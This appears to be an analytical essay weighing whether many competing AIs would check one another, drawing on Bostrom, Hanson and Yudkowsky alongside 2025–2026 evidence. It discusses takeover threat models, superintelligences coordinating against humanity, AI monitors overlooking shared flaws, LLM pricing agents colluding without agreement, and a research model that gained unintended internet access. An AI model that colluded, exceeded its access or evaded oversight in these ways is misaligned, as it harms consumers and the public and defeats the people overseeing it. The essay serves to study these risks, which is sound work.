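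Different AIs can also cause a failure together that none would cause alone. Bostrom cited the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. Those programs were simple, and AIs that can plan and reason strategically might fail together in new ways. They might also be better than humans at coordinating.

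Even if a balance formed, Bostrom saw no reason to be confident that it would last. One AI or a coalition of AIs might make a breakthrough that gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The balance would have to survive every such breakthrough to protect people, because an AI that wanted to dominate would need only one success.

Bostrom added that if having many AIs did help with control, it might be better for one developer to build them all, since it could make sure they were equally capable. AIs from a single developer might be more alike, and so more likely to fail in the same way at the same time, but open development also makes designs alike. Bostrom couldn't say which would produce more variety. The founders could hardly have accepted having a single developer build all the AIs, since that was the monopoly they wanted to prevent.

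### When the argument would work

Bostrom then described assumptions under which openness would help. One is that AIs of the same design make each other safer as long as they have different goals. Separate developers would naturally give their AIs different goals, but a single developer would not, because an AI with someone else's goal doesn't work purely for its owner. Another assumption is that no AI is strong enough to take over, alone or with allies. The AIs might then compete for human customers and investors by offering good deals, as companies do.

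This is close to Hanson's picture. Its weak point is the assumption that developers can give their AIs the goals they intend, because the same flaw in control might prevent all of them from doing so.

Even on these assumptions, Bostrom thought the arrangement might need a state powerful enough to regulate the AIs and enforce the law. Without one, he questioned how long the balance would last and how humans would fare. He offered seventeenth-century Europe as a less attractive comparison, in which the AIs are the stronger states and human populations are small principalities that seek safety by joining the winning coalition.

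Hanson expects AIs to keep the law because they fear one another. Bostrom argues that somebody must also be able to enforce the law on behalf of humans. But a state that can overrule the strongest AIs would probably need very strong AIs of its own, so citizens would have to control that state too.

### If attack is easier than defence

Bostrom expected openness to make a singleton less likely, and he saw this as a possible disadvantage. The agency at the top of a singleton can act on many people's wishes, so someone can want a singleton and still oppose rule by a small group.

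Bostrom wanted global coordination partly because attack may turn out to be easier than defence. For example, a microorganism that devastates the natural environment might become cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. In a world with many independent powers, somebody would then probably release it eventually, by accident, in a war, as part of a blackmail attempt, or out of a wish to end the world. This becomes harder to avoid as more actors get the technology.

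This is a direct objection to the misuse claim. Bostrom didn't show that any technology will work this way. But the danger could come from biotechnology, cyberwarfare, drones or something not yet invented, and one such technology might be enough.

He also worried about digital minds. Independent owners would have strong incentives to keep copying digital workers until another copy earned no more than it cost to run. If one country protected these workers' welfare, owners could move production elsewhere. A balance of power might then prevent any one actor from dominating, but also leave nobody able to stop the copying.

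### Capture by a small group

Bostrom conceded that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of AI, and more likely that many people's preferences influence the future. He thought this might matter a lot to people alive today, because if a future civilisation is extremely rich, getting some share of its wealth matters much more to each person than getting a large one.

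But he also described a case in which sharing ideas helps a small group take everything. In a footnote, he supposed that building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds a given idea with probability

*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

and finds all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* researchers finds a given idea with probability

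*q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*)

so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the loner to succeed.

Suppose that *r* is 0.01, the team has ten members, and everyone works for one year:

| Key ideas still missing | Loner's chance | Team's chance | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 9.6 times |
| Three | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,160 | about 875 times |

Publishing ideas leaves each group with fewer to find. If three ideas are missing, it would take about 875 people working separately to match a team of ten's chance of finding them all, but if only one is missing, ten people would be enough. Openness therefore removes most of a large team's advantage and makes it more likely that an unknown small group finishes first.

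That weakens the monopoly claim if the last idea sets off a hard takeoff and the winner already has enough computing power. One small group would then control the result, even though many people had a chance to win. A large company or national project might at least be accountable to more people.

Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out the cost of computing. If computing power is the main obstacle, openness instead favours whoever owns the most machines. Bostrom thought that this would tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and political power, but that a single company would find it harder to monopolise the world's computing power than to make a secret breakthrough.

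He didn't know whether ideas or hardware would matter more. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power, and a need that large makes it less likely that someone working in a garage will build it first.

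## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

OpenAI's founders and Hanson expected many AIs to stay close in strength and check one another, while Alexander and Bostrom doubted it. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on the dispute, though it comes from AIs much weaker than the superintelligences they debated.

### Do rivals stay close?

All three claims fail if one AI gets far ahead of the rest. If rivals stay close, the monopoly claim looks much stronger, but that isn't enough to support the misuse and control claims, because AIs of equal strength might be bad at defence or might side with each other.

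The leading companies' public models are now very close. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. According to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which appeared about a week later, Hong (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of the index with Fable. Google was somewhat further back, with Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

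Which company leads also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from 11 fields but thought it was bad at software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the model second on its own index.

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months. In 2025 Alexander had put the lag at a year or two. With a shorter lag, his argument that open models would be too weak to check a superintelligence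 requires a faster takeoff.

These figures cover only models that companies have released. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Progress has also been more gradual than Alexander feared. In his example of a hard takeoff, an AI goes from being as smart as a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, within a month. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, but only after several competing companies had spent years releasing successive models. So far this fits Hanson's view that progress rarely comes in large jumps, but the next stage could still go faster.

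Cotra (2026), an AI researcher, argued in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a company might be able to. Cotra agreed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, but argued that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will amount to much more progress.

Suppose one company is three months ahead when its AIs make its research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival's AI might then be useless as a defence against the leader's AI, and people would have to rely on the leader's AI for that protection.

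A short lead doesn't always grow like this, because the rival's research also speeds up three months later, and the leader might run short of chips in the meantime. Cotra wrote that the outcome depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar point about a very fast takeoff. The first project to build AGI could give power back to others by open-sourcing its models, but only if it chose to.

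Cotra suggested requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The first rule would stop a company from secretly using a much stronger AI than anyone else can buy. Both rules would need an outside body to check that companies complied.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody has solved the control problem, so it leaves out scenarios in which nobody controls the AIs. It rests largely on one person's gut estimates, as nonplus acknowledged.

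Most of that 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company's leader total about 8%, which is low mainly because the company's government could see the danger and stop it. If nonplus is right, a close race between companies removes only part of the risk. Several equal companies can keep each other from dominating, but they may not be able to stop a government that takes control of one or all of them.

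Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, named three things that make such a takeover more likely: AI workers that are loyal only to an institution's leader, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. Giving many people access to AI mainly addresses the last of these. If soldiers and officials are replaced by AIs loyal to the president, the president no longer depends on people who might refuse an order, even if every citizen has a good chatbot.

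### Does defence keep up with attack?

If people with ordinary AIs can stop attackers with ordinary AIs, the misuse claim can be true. Good defences would also help the control claim, because an escaped AI would find fewer computers to break into. If attack is much easier, every extra person with a strong AI adds to the danger, however many of them mean well. Easy attack could either support or weaken the monopoly claim, since weak groups could deter a would-be dictator by threatening to strike back, but the strongest group might disable its rivals first.

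The best evidence so far comes from computer security. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illicit resellers. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

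Both sides can find support in this. Open models helped the attackers, and the well-meaning majority didn't prevent the rise. But the victims could have used defences that already existed. Defence is still difficult because every hospital and small firm needs good security, while an attacker only has to find the ones that lack it.

Models are also getting better at attacking software. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its usual safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a second test, ExploitGym, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 42.4%. Defenders can use the same skill to work out which flaws to fix first.

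Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for this kind of work, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model as skilled as Astra about half a year after Astra's release, and could retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

Companies can use the interval to give defenders a head start. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The public gets Fable, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

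This arrangement is meant to protect people by keeping access unequal, so it is closer to Alexander's advice than to Altman's. It can work only if defenders fix the flaws before open models catch up. It also leaves out many of the small website owners and water plants that Naam wanted to help, and lets a private company decide who counts as a defender.

Defence is easier in software than in biology, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while people can't protect their bodies against a new disease that quickly. Even if defenders do well in cybersecurity, Bostrom's worry about an engineered microorganism remains.

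### Would AIs check each other?

The control claim fails if other AIs side with the one that escapes, or if they all go wrong at once. Shared flaws also weaken the misuse claim, since one trick might get an attacker past every defender's AI. They weaken the monopoly claim less, because two selfish companies with similar AIs can still block each other.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to side with each other. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that they could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, which humans can't do reliably. If 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, he thought the 20 would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out. Cotra described a smaller version, in which the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries work together to disempower both governments, even though their goals differ.

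Hanson, by contrast, expected each AI to hold back from turning on others for fear of being the next victim. Yudkowsky argued that if AIs could inspect each other's code and confirm that a promise was sincere, a coalition could credibly promise not to turn on its own members, which would remove the reason for that fear. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its parameters, so studying current AIs can't settle this disagreement.

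AIs can fail together without plotting, however, and researchers have measured how alike their mistakes are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
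| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models would share some mistakes anyway, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

The same researchers had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview at all. When each firm used a randomly picked model, about 20% got none. Part of this difference is fair, because weak applicants should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom the models all underrate gains little by applying elsewhere.

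Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. They measured similarity as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Models from different developers were more similar by this measure the more capable they were. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. An AI that watches another AI may therefore overlook the very mistakes it would make itself.

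Both studies used exam-style questions and models that are now old. Two AIs that make the same mistake in chemistry won't necessarily escape control together. Still, the results are evidence for Bostrom's concern that AIs from different companies may share the same flaws.

Even a small chance of a shared flaw can matter more than the number of AIs. Suppose five AIs guard a system and each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that disables all five, they fail together at least 5% of the time, which is 5,000 times as often. Adding more AIs with the same flaw would never bring the figure below 5%.

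Competing AIs can also work against outsiders without any agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and didn't suggest cooperating. The agents couldn't communicate, and saw only past prices and their own firm's sales and profits.

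The economists ran this market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. With instructions that stressed profit and didn't mention undercutting, the firms together earned close to what a monopolist would. When the economists added a plan to avoid a price war to an agent's notes, the agent set higher prices. The results also held for the newer GPT-5.2.

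Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether a mixture of models would compete harder. Cheap models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI set prices for four firms over 200 rounds, in 11 combinations with 20 runs each. Lee measured collusion as

collusion = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means ordinary competition and 100% means that the firms earn as much as a monopolist. Markets with only Claude models reached 79%, those with only Gemini 72%, and those with only DeepSeek 24%. Markets with only GPT models showed no collusion by this measure, but that was because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drives customers away.

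On average, mixing models made no significant difference to collusion. But markets with one model from each company had less collusion than the average single-model market, so mixing helped when there was enough variety.

These agents did what their owners asked, so the experiments aren't evidence that AIs would escape control together. They do weaken Hanson's argument that competition will stop AI landlords and employers from exploiting people. Competition law might not help either, because it generally requires an agreement, as Lee noted, and these agents made none. Lee also noted that collusion is harder to sustain among more firms, which supports Hanson if there are many independent AIs, but less so if thousands of firms use copies of the same few models.

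### Can a leader in a close race still slow down?

If a company can stop for safety work without losing its place, a close race can prevent a monopoly without making escapes and misuse much more likely. If it can't, the equality that helps prevent a monopoly also means that more companies release AIs they haven't made safe. Other AIs would then have more escapes and misuse to contain.

OpenAI provided a small test of this in 2026. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ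 reports*, 2026). Yet by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and was roughly level with Anthropic.

Some pauses are therefore possible even in a close race. But this one lasted 11 days, compared with six months in Bostrom's example, and a company that shelves one model can keep working on the next. OpenAI was also responding to something that had already gone wrong. Stopping for a danger that nobody has seen yet, as Alexander thought might be necessary, is probably harder.

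A leading company that stood still for six months would have lost far more ground. The best open-weight model was only 93 days behind in December, so about halfway through those six months, the company could have fallen behind a model that anyone can download. This assumes that open-weight developers would keep up their pace without new closed models to learn from.

A long pause would hurt each company less if its rivals paused too. Three leading companies might agree to one, but the developers a few months behind them, including Amazon and several Chinese companies, would also have to join. Cotra saw the same conflict in any deliberate attempt to keep companies level, since a closer race leaves less slack for making AI safe.
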